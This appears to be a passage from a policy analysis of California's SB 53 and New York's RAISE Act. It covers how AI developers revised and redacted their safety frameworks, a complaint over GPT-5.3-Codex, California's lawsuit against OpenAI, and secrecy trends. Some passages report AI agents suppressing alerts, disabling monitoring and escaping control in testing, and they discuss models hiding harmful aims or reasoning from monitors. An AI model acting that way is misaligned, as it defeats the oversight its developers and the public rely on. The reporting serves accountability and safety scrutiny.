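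Of the 18 people who wrote or advised on Ziosi's report, one has since moved to Cal OES, one to Anthropic and one to OpenAI, which suggests how small the field is. These moves don't suggest that anyone acted improperly, and states acquire expertise through hires like the one at Cal OES. But regulators and auditors will have to recruit from the same small group as the companies they check, and the companies can usually pay more. The delays until 2028 and 2029 leave some time to train others.

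Developers can also object that every additional reader is another possible leak. An auditor who knows how several companies protect their model weights would be an attractive target for a foreign intelligence service. Having auditors read the documents on the developer's premises reduces this risk considerably, because it leaves little to steal from the auditors' offices. But it also makes the audit worse, because without copies, auditors can't easily compare this year's documents with last year's or defend their conclusions if the company disputes them.

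California's AB 1405, by contrast, requires auditors to keep the documentation behind their findings for at least ten years. An earlier version also restricted the disclosure of confidential information, but the enacted text does not. Contracts and accountants' professional duties will still protect some of that information. If a firm audits one developer under both states' laws, the developer may forbid it to take away papers that California requires it to keep. Either the developer would then have to relax its rules, or California would have to accept an audit file with less evidence.

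## What developers have published since the laws took effect

Illinois's audits don't start until 2028, so for now outsiders mostly have to judge developers by what the developers publish. The leading developers were publishing safety frameworks well before any law required it. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collects the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks. All twelve developers had released at least a draft by the end of February 2025, seven months before Newsom signed SB 53. The table gives the dates for six of them.

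| Developer | First framework | Latest documents in Zhu's collection |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 and Frontier Compliance Framework 2 (both July 2026) |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) and Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
| Google | May 2024 | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 (April 2026) |
| Meta | February 2025 | Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2 (April 2026) |
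| Microsoft | February 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework (February 2026) |
| xAI | February 2025 (draft) | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework (June 2026) |

SB 53 and the EU code seem to have produced a second generation of documents from these companies, none of which published its first framework because of them. Anthropic released its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, becoming the first major developer to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). On 30 December, two days before the act took effect, xAI replaced its "Risk Management Framework" with one whose title nearly matches the statute's term for such documents.

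It is hard to tell which law a company's document is meant to satisfy. Anthropic says its compliance framework covers harmful manipulation as well as weapons, cyberattacks, sabotage and loss of control. California's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't include manipulation, but the EU code does, so the framework is probably meant to satisfy both.

### Thresholds, security and outside testing

Until June 2026, xAI's framework set an unusually measurable threshold, requiring a model to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model will lie under pressure. The standard was lenient, since a model that lied in 49% of cases would pass, but anyone with access to the model could check it. The framework of 30 June replaced this threshold with general criteria for acceptable "systemic risk", including a margin of safety. This is the language of the EU code,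 whose safety chapter xAI has signed, so regulation may have contributed to the change.

Google DeepMind had made a similar change in September 2025, before SB 53 took effect. Google announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. One threshold had covered a model that could be used, or had been used, to accelerate AI progress substantially, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024. The new version drops that example and covers only a model that "has been used" in this way. A model can now cross the threshold only after the acceleration has happened, so crossing it gives no advance warning.

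Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to build them, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that its models may give relevant attackers significant uplift but concluded that the models don't meet the new threshold. On a plain reading, the models might well have met the old one.

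Companies have a reasonable defence for such changes. They wrote the early thresholds before they knew much about what the models would do, and a threshold that every useful biology assistant crosses doesn't help them decide which models need extra safeguards. But readers need to see a change to judge whether it was a correction or a retreat. The changelog in Anthropic's compliance framework has an entry for 8 June 2026 that records a revised threshold for chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". This is apparently the same change, but the entry doesn't indicate that the threshold went up. Zhu found that Anthropic had removed the three earlier versions from the portal that hosts the framework, so readers there couldn't compare them.

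Anthropic moved a commitment on protecting model weights from one document to another. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025, it promised plans for auditing its security programme, which it expected to include checks on a sample of controls and regular tests by well-known outside experts. The next version, in February 2026, left this out. The nearest equivalent is now in Anthropic's SB 53 compliance framework, which describes security controls as "regularly tested and independently reviewed". This commitment is vaguer, but California can probably enforce it more easily because it is in that framework.

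OpenAI also weakened its commitment to outside testing, though well before SB 53. In 2023 it promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" for model releases. The April 2025 version left third-party evaluation to the company's discretion, and none of the twelve items in its changelog mentioned the change. SB 53 requires only that developers describe how they use third parties, so the discretionary wording seems to satisfy it.

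The most direct sign of the law's influence is a weakened commitment in Microsoft's framework. The company had promised to discuss improvements to the framework every six months. In February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, the minimum frequency under both SB 53 and the EU code. Microsoft explained in its changelog that it was "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations".

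### Changes that developers didn't announce

Zhu also measured how much readers can learn about such changes from developers' explanations. He compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions from seven developers, divided them into 710 commitments and traced what happened to each. A change counted as material if it altered, for example, a commitment's scope, its threshold, how strongly it bound the company or what happened after a bad test result. Zhu then checked whether someone who read only the company's changelog or announcement would learn that a commitment had changed and in which direction.

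Developers had explained eight of the twelve revisions, which contained 392 material changes. They fully identified 140 of these changes (36%). They gave the general subject of another 134 (34%) but not the direction or substance, as Microsoft did with the word "adjusting". They didn't mention the remaining 118 (30%).

| Revision | Material changes | Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | Fully identified by the developer |
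|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | 42 | 30 | 18 |
| Google, September 2025 | 32 | 17 | 8 |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | 21 | 9 | 3 |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | 86 | 56 | 28 |
| Meta, April 2026 | 81 | 11 | 27 |
| Google, April 2026 | 27 | 6 | 14 |
| xAI, June 2026 | 44 | 24 | No explanation found |

Across all twelve revisions, three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Developers fully identified 30% of the weakenings, compared with 48% of the strengthenings. In April 2026, for instance, Google fully identified eight of its ten strengthened commitments and none of its six weakened ones.

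However, when Zhu counted only the changes that developers didn't mention at all, the gap almost disappeared, at 33% against 30%. Developers mentioned weakenings about as often as other changes, but were more likely to describe them in terms that didn't reveal they were weakenings.

Developers can weaken a commitment openly, as Meta did. Its 2025 framework called for the company not to release a model in its "high" risk category. The 2026 version lets Meta deploy such a model if it has validated safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate, and Meta recorded the change from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" in the changelog. Most of Meta's other changes were new commitments.

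These figures depend heavily on judgement. Claude models did much of the coding under Zhu's direction, and no second person coded the changes independently. When two other Claude models recoded a sample, they agreed well on which changes were material but less well on whether a developer had announced a change fully or only in part. Using Anthropic's models to assess Anthropic and its competitors is also a little awkward, although Zhu has published the texts and codes so that others can check them. When he counted sections of a framework instead of single commitments, the share that developers hadn't fully identified fell from 64% to 49%. Zhu does not claim that anyone meant to hide anything.

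Developers' explanations did not improve after SB 53 took effect. They left 60% of changes not fully identified in the three revisions before January 2026 and 67% in the five afterwards. The two periods cover different sets of companies, so the comparison can't show that the law made explanations worse. Only Anthropic and Google have explained revisions in both periods. The share of changes not fully identified rose from 56% to 67% for Anthropic and fell from 75% to 48% for Google.

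xAI's revision of June 2026 may have needed a published justification under SB 53. Zhu counted 44 material changes in xAI's new version and found no explanation of them from the company. He doesn't accuse xAI of breaking the law, and his definition of a material change applies to single commitments, while the act applies an undefined term to the whole framework. xAI may also have given its reasons somewhere he didn't find. Still, if swapping a numerical threshold for a general one isn't a material modification, it's hard to think of what would be.

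Zhu proposes that the law require developers to list each material change and its direction. A *redline*, a copy with every edit marked, would provide most of this information, and Anthropic has published one for each of its last several revisions except the largest. However, a company could bury an important edit among hundreds of trivial ones. The redline Zhu examined showed all five material changes, but a reader couldn't tell the direction of two of them. Even so, companies already have these comparisons because their own lawyers need them, so publishing them would take almost no extra work.

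### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's largest revision was version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it published on 24 February 2026 without a redline. This version dropped the company's best-known promise, which it had already weakened. In 2023 Anthropic committed to pause training or delay new models whenever its ability to build them outran its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. In October 2024 it replaced this commitment with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk", which could mean using temporary safeguards. Zhu found no mention of this change in the changelog.

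Until version 3.0, the policy still included a narrower promise. If a model in training became as capable as one that needed stronger security, Anthropic would pause until it had that security. Version 3.0 commits Anthropic to delay only if it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It can stop delaying once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

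Anthropic announced this change openly. In its post, it said it wanted to make unilateral commitments that were difficult but achievable in the current environment, while setting out what the whole industry should do. Presumably, its reasoning is that a company that pauses alone lets less careful rivals take the lead and gains little safety in return. But a promise to pause only when far ahead doesn't apply in a close race, when companies are most tempted to cut corners.

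SB 53's requirements here depend on which document counts as Anthropic's framework. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic calls the policy its "voluntary framework", and it wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53. If only the compliance framework counts, the act didn't require Anthropic to publish or explain anything about the pause. If the policy counts as well, Anthropic had 30 days to publish the new text and a justification, and its announcement would almost certainly have been enough. Either way, the company was free to drop the promise, since neither California nor New York requires a developer to pause.

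Anthropic also changed its compliance framework six days later. According to the framework's changelog, the company revised the risk tiers in all four categories on 2 March to "better align with our evolving threat models and capability assessments". Readers can't check on Anthropic's portal whether the first version contained a promise to pause, because that version is one of the withdrawn texts.

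Two months before dropping the pause, Anthropic argued that SB 53 would ensure that companies' transparency commitments "can't be abandoned quietly", a phrase reported in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Plan to Comply With State AI Law* (2025). The pause was not a transparency commitment, and Anthropic dropped it openly, but it was less open about some other changes. By Zhu's count, its explanation of version 3.0, which was about 14,000 words long, didn't mention 27 of the 86 material changes, including the removal of a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

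Version 3.0 also added 26 commitments. Anthropic now publishes regular Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets goals for its safety work. The roadmap's record of changes is more informative than those of most frameworks. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic recorded a change to its promise about Claude's constitution, the document that describes how the model should behave. It had planned to publish an updated constitution within 90 days of relevant internal updates, but the 90 days now start when it deploys a model trained on the new version. The record includes both rules, so readers can tell that the public may have to wait longer.

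Overall, Anthropic replaced a promise about its actions with promises to disclose information. California did much the same when it replaced SB 1047 with SB 53.

### Redactions in Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's risk reports contain the best-documented redactions by any of these companies. METR, the nonprofit that later investigated the Hugging Face attack, has read some of the reports in full. Before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic gave METR the redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on *sabotage*, the danger that a model acts on its own and contributes to a later catastrophe. METR used them for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic acknowledged that METR's questions had exposed internal miscommunications about whether its training might have taught models to leave harmful aims out of their written reasoning. An auditor who had seen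 only the public text might not have known to ask those questions.

Anthropic repeated the arrangement in early 2026 for its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. According to METR's later *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic removed five passages from the public version. METR read those passages and a draft of an internal review, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which has a section on the redactions, found that Anthropic's report generally represented the evidence clearly but would have benefited from more analysis in places.

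METR reviewed two versions of that report, dated 11 February and 3 March, and expected Anthropic to revise the public text to resemble the second. Much the same happened with the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026, which METR (2026) reviewed in May. Outside reviewers therefore seem to have changed the public text as well as vouching for unpublished material.

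Anthropic redacted only five passages, but even one sentence could contain the weakest point in its argument. The redactions are easier to accept because someone outside the company read the redacted text and published an opinion of the whole report. Anthropic chose the reviewer, so this check is weaker than the randomly assigned audits in Gujarat, but it's more than SB 53 requires.

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 was less reassuring. According to The Next Web, the company redacted an incident from it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, can now demand an outside audit of these reports but hadn't asked for one. Claude is the only reader of the redacted incident the article mentions, and it gave its own judgement of it. A model may be a useful extra check on a long document, but it is hardly independent of the company that trained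 it.

The redaction rules in SB 53 probably don't apply to these reports, because Anthropic produces them under its voluntary policy. Anthropic doesn't have to justify its redactions or keep the full text unless it also uses a report to meet a statutory duty. The reports also assess the risks of Anthropic's internal use of its models, a subject on which California requires only a confidential summary. So the most informative documents, and the redactions that outsiders know most about, mostly come from voluntary disclosure.

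### What transparency scores measure

Published scores of developers' transparency mostly measure something other than compliance with the laws. Zhu notes that the Foundation Model Transparency Index has found transparency declining after an initial improvement. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though part of that fall may come from the indicators and companies added in the 2025 edition. IBM scored highest, at 95, although its models are probably too small for SB 53 to cover.

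A frontier developer could comply fully with SB 53 and still score poorly on the index, which gives credit for disclosing information about training data and computing power that the act lets companies withhold. It could also document its data thoroughly and still break the law by skipping a test it had committed to in its framework. The 2025 scores predate SB 53 taking effect, so they can serve as a baseline for later editions but can't show the act's effects.

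Other studies score the frameworks themselves. Zhu considers one by Stelling and colleagues the most thorough. It assesses twelve developers against 65 criteria. These scores measure frameworks against good risk management, a higher standard than the law sets. They go out of date when a company revises its framework, so Zhu suggests that researchers state which version they scored and score each new one.

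Automated compliance datasets need even more caution. *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026) pairs legal rules with real cases, and it labels the documentation of Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B as violating SB 53. But Mistral released that model in late 2023, two years before the act took effect. The "rule" is also only the legislature's finding that voluntary reporting had been inconsistent, which creates no obligation. An AI system trained on such examples could learn to flag violations where the law imposes no duty.

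A fairer test would check whether each framework addresses the ten subjects SB 53 lists. Someone would still have to decide how much detail is enough, which Ziosi and colleagues treat as one of the choices California has yet to make in implementing the law.

### How much the laws changed

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can, and argues that it holds developers to their safety commitments. The record supports the second claim only in a limited sense, because the laws can hold a developer to its current commitments but don't stop it from weakening them.

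The changes most plausibly due to the laws are modest. Anthropic wrote a separate framework to comply. When xAI renamed its framework in December 2025, it added five commitments, strengthened three others and weakened only one. The timing is hard to attribute to chance, though the EU code may also have contributed. But Microsoft made its reviews less frequent, and xAI dropped its numerical threshold six months after renaming its framework.

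Anthropic's conduct is weak evidence of SB 53's effect, because the company was already doing most of what the law requires. It endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it (Anthropic, 2025). A company that already publishes its framework gives up little by endorsing a duty to publish, and it benefits if its competitors have to do the same.

The laws' main effect may be to deter companies from weakening or withdrawing their frameworks. In March 2025 Meta replaced its framework with a new text under the same version number. The original had covered models that would match or exceed the most capable ones available, and the replacement covered only those that would exceed them. Today Meta would have to publish a justification if such a change were material, and it couldn't lawfully withdraw the framework. Competition has become fiercer since 2025, and without the laws some companies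 might have stopped publishing by now. Nobody can observe how many, so a count of published documents can't measure this effect.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation that a company had broken SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as having "High" cyber capability under its own framework as a precaution. According to Fortune (2026), the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards that the framework required at that level. These safeguards were meant to stop a model from deceiving or working against its developer.

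OpenAI read its framework as requiring these safeguards only when a model could also work autonomously for long periods, and it didn't believe this model could. The Midas Project replied that if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is".

This is how the law's supporters hoped it would work. An outside group compared a company's promises with its reporting on a model and found an apparent mismatch without needing confidential information. The case also shows how much a developer can gain from ambiguity in a document it wrote. SB 53's good-faith exception covers false statements but not failures to follow a framework. If a court preferred the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI might therefore still be liable even if it sincerely believed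 its own reading. That sincerity would at least be an argument for a smaller penalty, since the amount depends on the severity of the violation.

The Midas Project couldn't take the question to court itself because only the attorney general can seek civil penalties under the act (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws. As of December 2026, the office doesn't appear to have announced any finding or penalty over GPT-5.3-Codex, so companies still don't know how it would interpret an ambiguous promise.

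Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that Attorney General Rob Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce the state's new AI laws. His office may have needed more technical staff for this work.

### California's suit against OpenAI

By early October, after the Hugging Face attack, Bonta's department had opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena on OpenAI, and it was continuing to monitor the wider industry's compliance with California law, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). OpenAI said it looked forward to providing information, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

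The state sued on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* gives a very different account of OpenAI's cooperation. It alleges that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If this is true, OpenAI still hadn't provided the unredacted text several weeks after the Attorney General's formal demand.

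According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office during the investigation that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. Most of those cases may have been minor, and the complaint's introduction doesn't define a loss of control. SB 53's publication requirements had not led OpenAI to disclose the number.

The complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition law and its public nuisance statute, not SB 53. Bonta had practical reasons to choose them. SB 53 provides for civil penalties but doesn't expressly let a court order a developer to change how it tests its models. The state wants such an order, and wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices the state calls risky, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Cal OES had also concluded that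 the attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, which would have made it awkward to sue over a failure to report it.

Some of the allegations nevertheless resemble violations of SB 53's rules on misleading statements and on following a published framework. The state claims that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and falsely assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. To rely on those rules, the state would have to show that the statements concerned a risk serious enough for the act to cover, and that the policies were in the published framework and not just in an internal manual. It doesn't have to show either under unfair competition law. That law also lets a plaintiff rely on breaches of other statutes, so the state could still use SB 53 violations to support its case.

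OpenAI objects that California's suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified. It points to the technical and independent reports it has published since the attack and says it has strengthened its safeguards. Bonta, in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), blames a culture at OpenAI that puts growth ahead of safety. No court has ruled on the allegations. The state has a financial interest in the AI industry, which attracted $366 billion in venture capital to California in 2026. About half of that was linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus.

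The suit may make companies more careful about what they disclose voluntarily. Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents it used internally had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring, and a later research report in which the company found that more capable models are harder to supervise. No transparency law clearly required OpenAI to publish either. A lawyer at another developer could conclude that it's safer to keep such findings private. The best counterargument is that the state is suing largely over reassuring statements OpenAI made before the attack, and would have had much less to sue over if the company had been candid then.

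## Do publication duties slow a move toward classification?

Only a government can classify information, so a company that keeps a safety finding private hasn't classified it. But a company can adopt many of the working habits of a classified programme, and a government can then start to make some of the decisions itself. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, published in June 2026 by the British defence think tank RUSI, argued that decisions about who may use frontier models were already moving out of open politics.

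Disclosure laws could affect how much stays secret or who decides what stays secret, two effects that people often conflate. Suppose SB 53 leads a developer to publish ten test summaries that it would otherwise have kept secret. The public learns more, but the company still decides what else to disclose. Now suppose a federal agency orders the company to withhold one of the ten. The amount of secrecy hardly changes, but the government has made the decision, as it would under classification.

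### Five features of classification

Classification differs from ordinary confidentiality in five main ways. The table compares each with what frontier developers do and with the two state laws.

| Classification | Frontier developers | SB 53 and the RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| A state authority decides what is secret | The company decides, though the federal government has sometimes restricted access to models | The legislature chooses the subjects to cover; the company chooses the redactions |
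| Officials grade information by the damage that disclosure would do | No common grades, but some models come in versions with different safeguards | No grades; some information goes to the public and some only to the state |
| Readers need a clearance and a need to know | Access by project at OpenAI, without a state clearance | California limits internal-use summaries to state staff who need to know |
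| People who disclose secrets can go to prison | Dismissal or a lawsuit; prison for stealing trade secrets | No penalty for leaks; some protection for employees who report dangers |
| Rules provide for eventual release | No general rule known | Developers keep redacted text for five years but never have to release it |

### Secrecy inside the companies

The way OpenAI divides up its work most closely resembles classification. City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* describes "information tenting", in which only staff who have been formally "read in" to a project may discuss it. It also says the company was developing its most sensitive projects offline. Wilkins, in *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems*, adds that computers there couldn't connect to the internet without approval. Both articles draw on the same Financial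 Times reporting from July 2025, so they don't confirm each other.

A November 2026 Reuters investigation makes OpenAI look much less like an intelligence agency. Five people familiar with the company say it kept most of its code in a single repository, according to the Reuters text carried by NDTV as *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*. Anyone with access could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work is kept in separate, strictly controlled repositories, and that the shared one doesn't contain model weights.

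The two accounts can both be true, since a company could restrict access to its next model and leave most other work open. But the openness had consequences. In July 2026, researchers from Hacktron AI, a security firm, broke into several employees' ChatGPT accounts and reached the shared repository. In October, the Justice Department announced charges against an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. OpenAI has been tightening its security, and according to one of Reuters' sources, it moved a quarter of its production engineers to this work in August. But it has reasons to limit these measures, because compartments slow research and many AI researchers come from universities and expect to discuss their ideas.

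Companies don't seem to grade documents on a common scale like the federal government's confidential, secret and top secret. They do offer different versions of a model to different customers. Anthropic built Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, which runs on the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, for selected organisations. These tiers control what customers can do with a model but don't determine what the company may say about it.

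Company secrecy and classification differ more in how leaks are punished. An employee who tells a journalist about a worrying test result usually risks being fired and sued, while someone who leaks a classified result risks prison. The government does prosecute people who steal companies' secrets, and in January 2026 a federal jury convicted a former Google employee of stealing AI secrets on behalf of China.

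The risk of losing a job can still keep people quiet. In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers during an investigation into a leak about its model designs, according to a Wall Street Journal article that Mint carried as *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. OpenAI said they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that it hadn't fired them for raising safety concerns. All three deny sharing confidential information with outsiders. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said that colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise concerns. He has an obvious interest in the dispute, but he is also someone colleagues would tell about such fears.

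Corporate secrecy can last longer than classification. Federal rules declassify most historically valuable records after 25 years, with exceptions, but a company can keep a trade secret for as long as it stays valuable and unknown.

### The federal government's interventions in 2026

Three federal actions in June 2026 came closer to classification than anything the companies had done themselves. The first was President Trump's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It tells agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are dangerous enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose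 those partners. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* notes that the order gives no criteria for choosing them.

A developer might therefore receive a classified assessment of its own model that it couldn't lawfully publish. The order also mentions nondisclosure requirements, but these seem mainly to protect developers from leaks by officials. The order expressly doesn't authorise mandatory licences for model releases.

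Ten days later the government acted without that voluntary process. Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick directed Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own staff, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic suspends latest AI models after US blocks access to foreigners* (2026). In response, the company disabled both models for everyone. It wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter hadn't explained the security concern in any detail. Anthropic believed officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, which it considered minor.

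The directive restricted access to Anthropic's models, but not what the company could publish about them. Anthropic publicly described the order and the alleged flaw on the day it received the letter, which it could hardly have done if officials had classified them. Two weeks later the government let it supply Mythos 5 to some trusted American organisations. Still, a rule that keeps some employees from using their own company's model because of their nationality looks a lot like a security clearance requirement. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* warns that developers and their customers may need to check users' nationality.

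In the third action, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (Gold, 2026) reports that Sam Altman told staff the government was approving access "customer by customer". *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*, a Reuters report published by TechCentral, says only that OpenAI shared the partners' details with the authorities, which would give the government less control. OpenAI didn't name the partners publicly. Altman said he didn't mind extensive testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers."

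The government has become more secretive about its own work on AI. The White House doesn't plan to publish the details of its framework for evaluating models, according to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found that the federal centre that tests models has also stopped publishing its research. The state laws can't prevent this because they apply only to developers.

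Later events, however, don't show steady movement toward state control. The accord that Trump signed with six companies in September relies on what he called "self-policing", and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) interprets it as a turn away from the June approach. In November the Justice Department created a task force to protect American AI from foreign states and criminals, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The task force may lead to more prosecutions of spies, but it doesn't give anyone the power to classify a company's research.

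### How the laws could hold secrecy back

In early 1939 the physicists Leo Szilard and Edward Teller tried to persuade Niels Bohr that they should continue researching nuclear fission but keep the results from the Nazis. Bohr insisted that "secrecy must never be introduced into physics". *Lock Down the Labs*, from *Situational Awareness* by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, quotes the exchange to argue for secrecy in AI. The exchange also shows that scientists can propose secrecy before any government imposes it.

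Frontier developers could make a similar agreement today about their research, but the large ones couldn't lawfully extend it to their safety frameworks. If they all stopped publishing how they deal with catastrophic risk, California could seek penalties from each of them. The law therefore sets a minimum level of disclosure that they must meet despite competition and fear of espionage, at least while the state is willing to enforce it.

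Enforceable promises can also slow a move toward secrecy. If a developer comes to see an outside laboratory as a security risk, it can't lawfully drop a published commitment to give that laboratory early access without explaining the change. This gives outsiders something specific to object to, and employees a text to cite when their managers ask them to go along with the change. It only works if the explanation is informative, and Zhu found that such explanations often aren't.

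The laws could also make a federal takeover easier to see. If an official classified a result that belongs in a transparency report, readers might learn from the redaction notice that national security had become a reason for withholding information. California's exception for federal contracts weakens this argument, since a contract could rule out the notice too.

SB 53's protection for employees is harder to assess, and the OpenAI dismissals show its limits. The three dismissed researchers say they had warned colleagues about new model designs that could be harder to control. SB 53 might protect those warnings if the researchers were covered employees and the danger met the law's high threshold. It doesn't protect conversations with an outside researcher, which OpenAI investigated. Employees who are afraid to message an outside expert can still write to the attorney general.

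### How the laws could leave secrecy intact

The same dispute exposes a weakness in how the laws separate risk management from research. Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in late 2024, write out intermediate steps, known as a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Researchers can read these steps for signs that a model is planning something it shouldn't, and OpenAI's staff used them to investigate the Hugging Face attack. According to the Journal, some AI company workers were discussing new designs this summer that would reason for longer while writing down less.

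On 1 September a news site claimed that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used such a technique. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the report "confused" but said he was worried about a race to build models that nobody can monitor. Such a design would be both a valuable trade secret and the main reason to worry about the model. Under the state laws, a company could omit the design from everything it publishes and describe its monitoring without explaining why the monitoring had become less effective.

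Voluntary access has the same problem. In October Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access" to its systems, but told its employees not to share certain categories of information, including model architectures, because they had a high risk of leaking. OpenAI ran a pilot with METR and Redwood Research, and METR said that OpenAI redacted some of the findings METR could share. Anthropic's reason is good, since an architecture is easy to describe and can't be made secret again once it leaks. But the restriction means that even an unusually well-informed outsider may be unable to report on this danger.

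Another argument is that the laws encourage companies to become more secretive internally. A large developer has to describe how it secures unreleased weights, and one with weak security would presumably rather improve it than write an embarrassing description. Guarding weights keeps little useful knowledge from the public, since few readers of a safety framework need the weights themselves. But the same security programme can divide employees into groups that know nothing about each other's work. Employees who aren't told about a project can't report problems with it, whatever protection the law offers.

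The laws probably did not cause much of this. The Financial Times reported OpenAI's new compartments in July 2025, before SB 53 became law, and City AM links them to the rival model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released that January. Fear of theft would have led companies to move in this direction anyway.

A more serious objection is that companies can redact what they publish, but this applies more to trade secrecy than to classification. Hattingh worries that unconditional protection now will strengthen companies' legal claim to secrecy later. If he is right, the laws help companies keep control over their information, possibly even against a state that wants to publish it, whereas classification would take that control away. California's need-to-know rule also limits who in government may read a summary, but it doesn't let any official decide what the company may say.

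Companies may also face some practical pressure not to redact too much. The law firm ZwillGen advises them to avoid redactions so heavy that their disclosures no longer serve their purpose. A cautious company might follow that advice even though nobody routinely checks what it removes.

### Internal use and unwritten findings

Developers might also respond by moving sensitive work outside the laws' scope. They could use their best models internally for longer, since a public report on a model isn't due until they deploy it. They could also avoid writing down conclusions that a regulator or a court might later demand.

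Developers have an incentive to keep models internal, but there is little evidence that they have acted on it. Keeping a model internal also gives a company a head start on its competitors and more time to fix problems, so a delayed release doesn't show that the company was avoiding a report. To test this, researchers would need to know when each model first came into serious internal use, so they could compare the gaps between internal use and release before and after January 2026. Developers seldom publish that date, though California might learn it from the confidential summaries it receives.

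A company could also use a limited release to delay its transparency report. Sharing a model mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deployment, so the company could describe its first customers as testers and put off the report until a wider release. This would be hard to defend if those customers were paying to use the model in their daily work.

The available evidence on written records is mixed. Some of the fired OpenAI researchers used disappearing messages with their outside contact, and Korbak called this a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley. If so, part of the industry's safety discussion already leaves no record. But these researchers were protecting their own conversations as employees, and two of them say that OpenAI's leaders gave the practice as a reason for firing them. By their account, the company didn't want its staff to leave fewer records, at least of conversations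 with outsiders. Reuters' description of research documents spread across Slack and GitHub also suggests that a frontier developer can't easily function without writing things down, because large teams need to know what others have tried.

A model that writes out less of its reasoning could cause a bigger loss of information, whatever the company's motive for building it, because its developer, an auditor and a court would all have fewer records of why it did something. Nobody appears to have claimed that companies are developing such models because of disclosure laws, and the likely gains in capability are enough to explain their interest.

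### Who should know what

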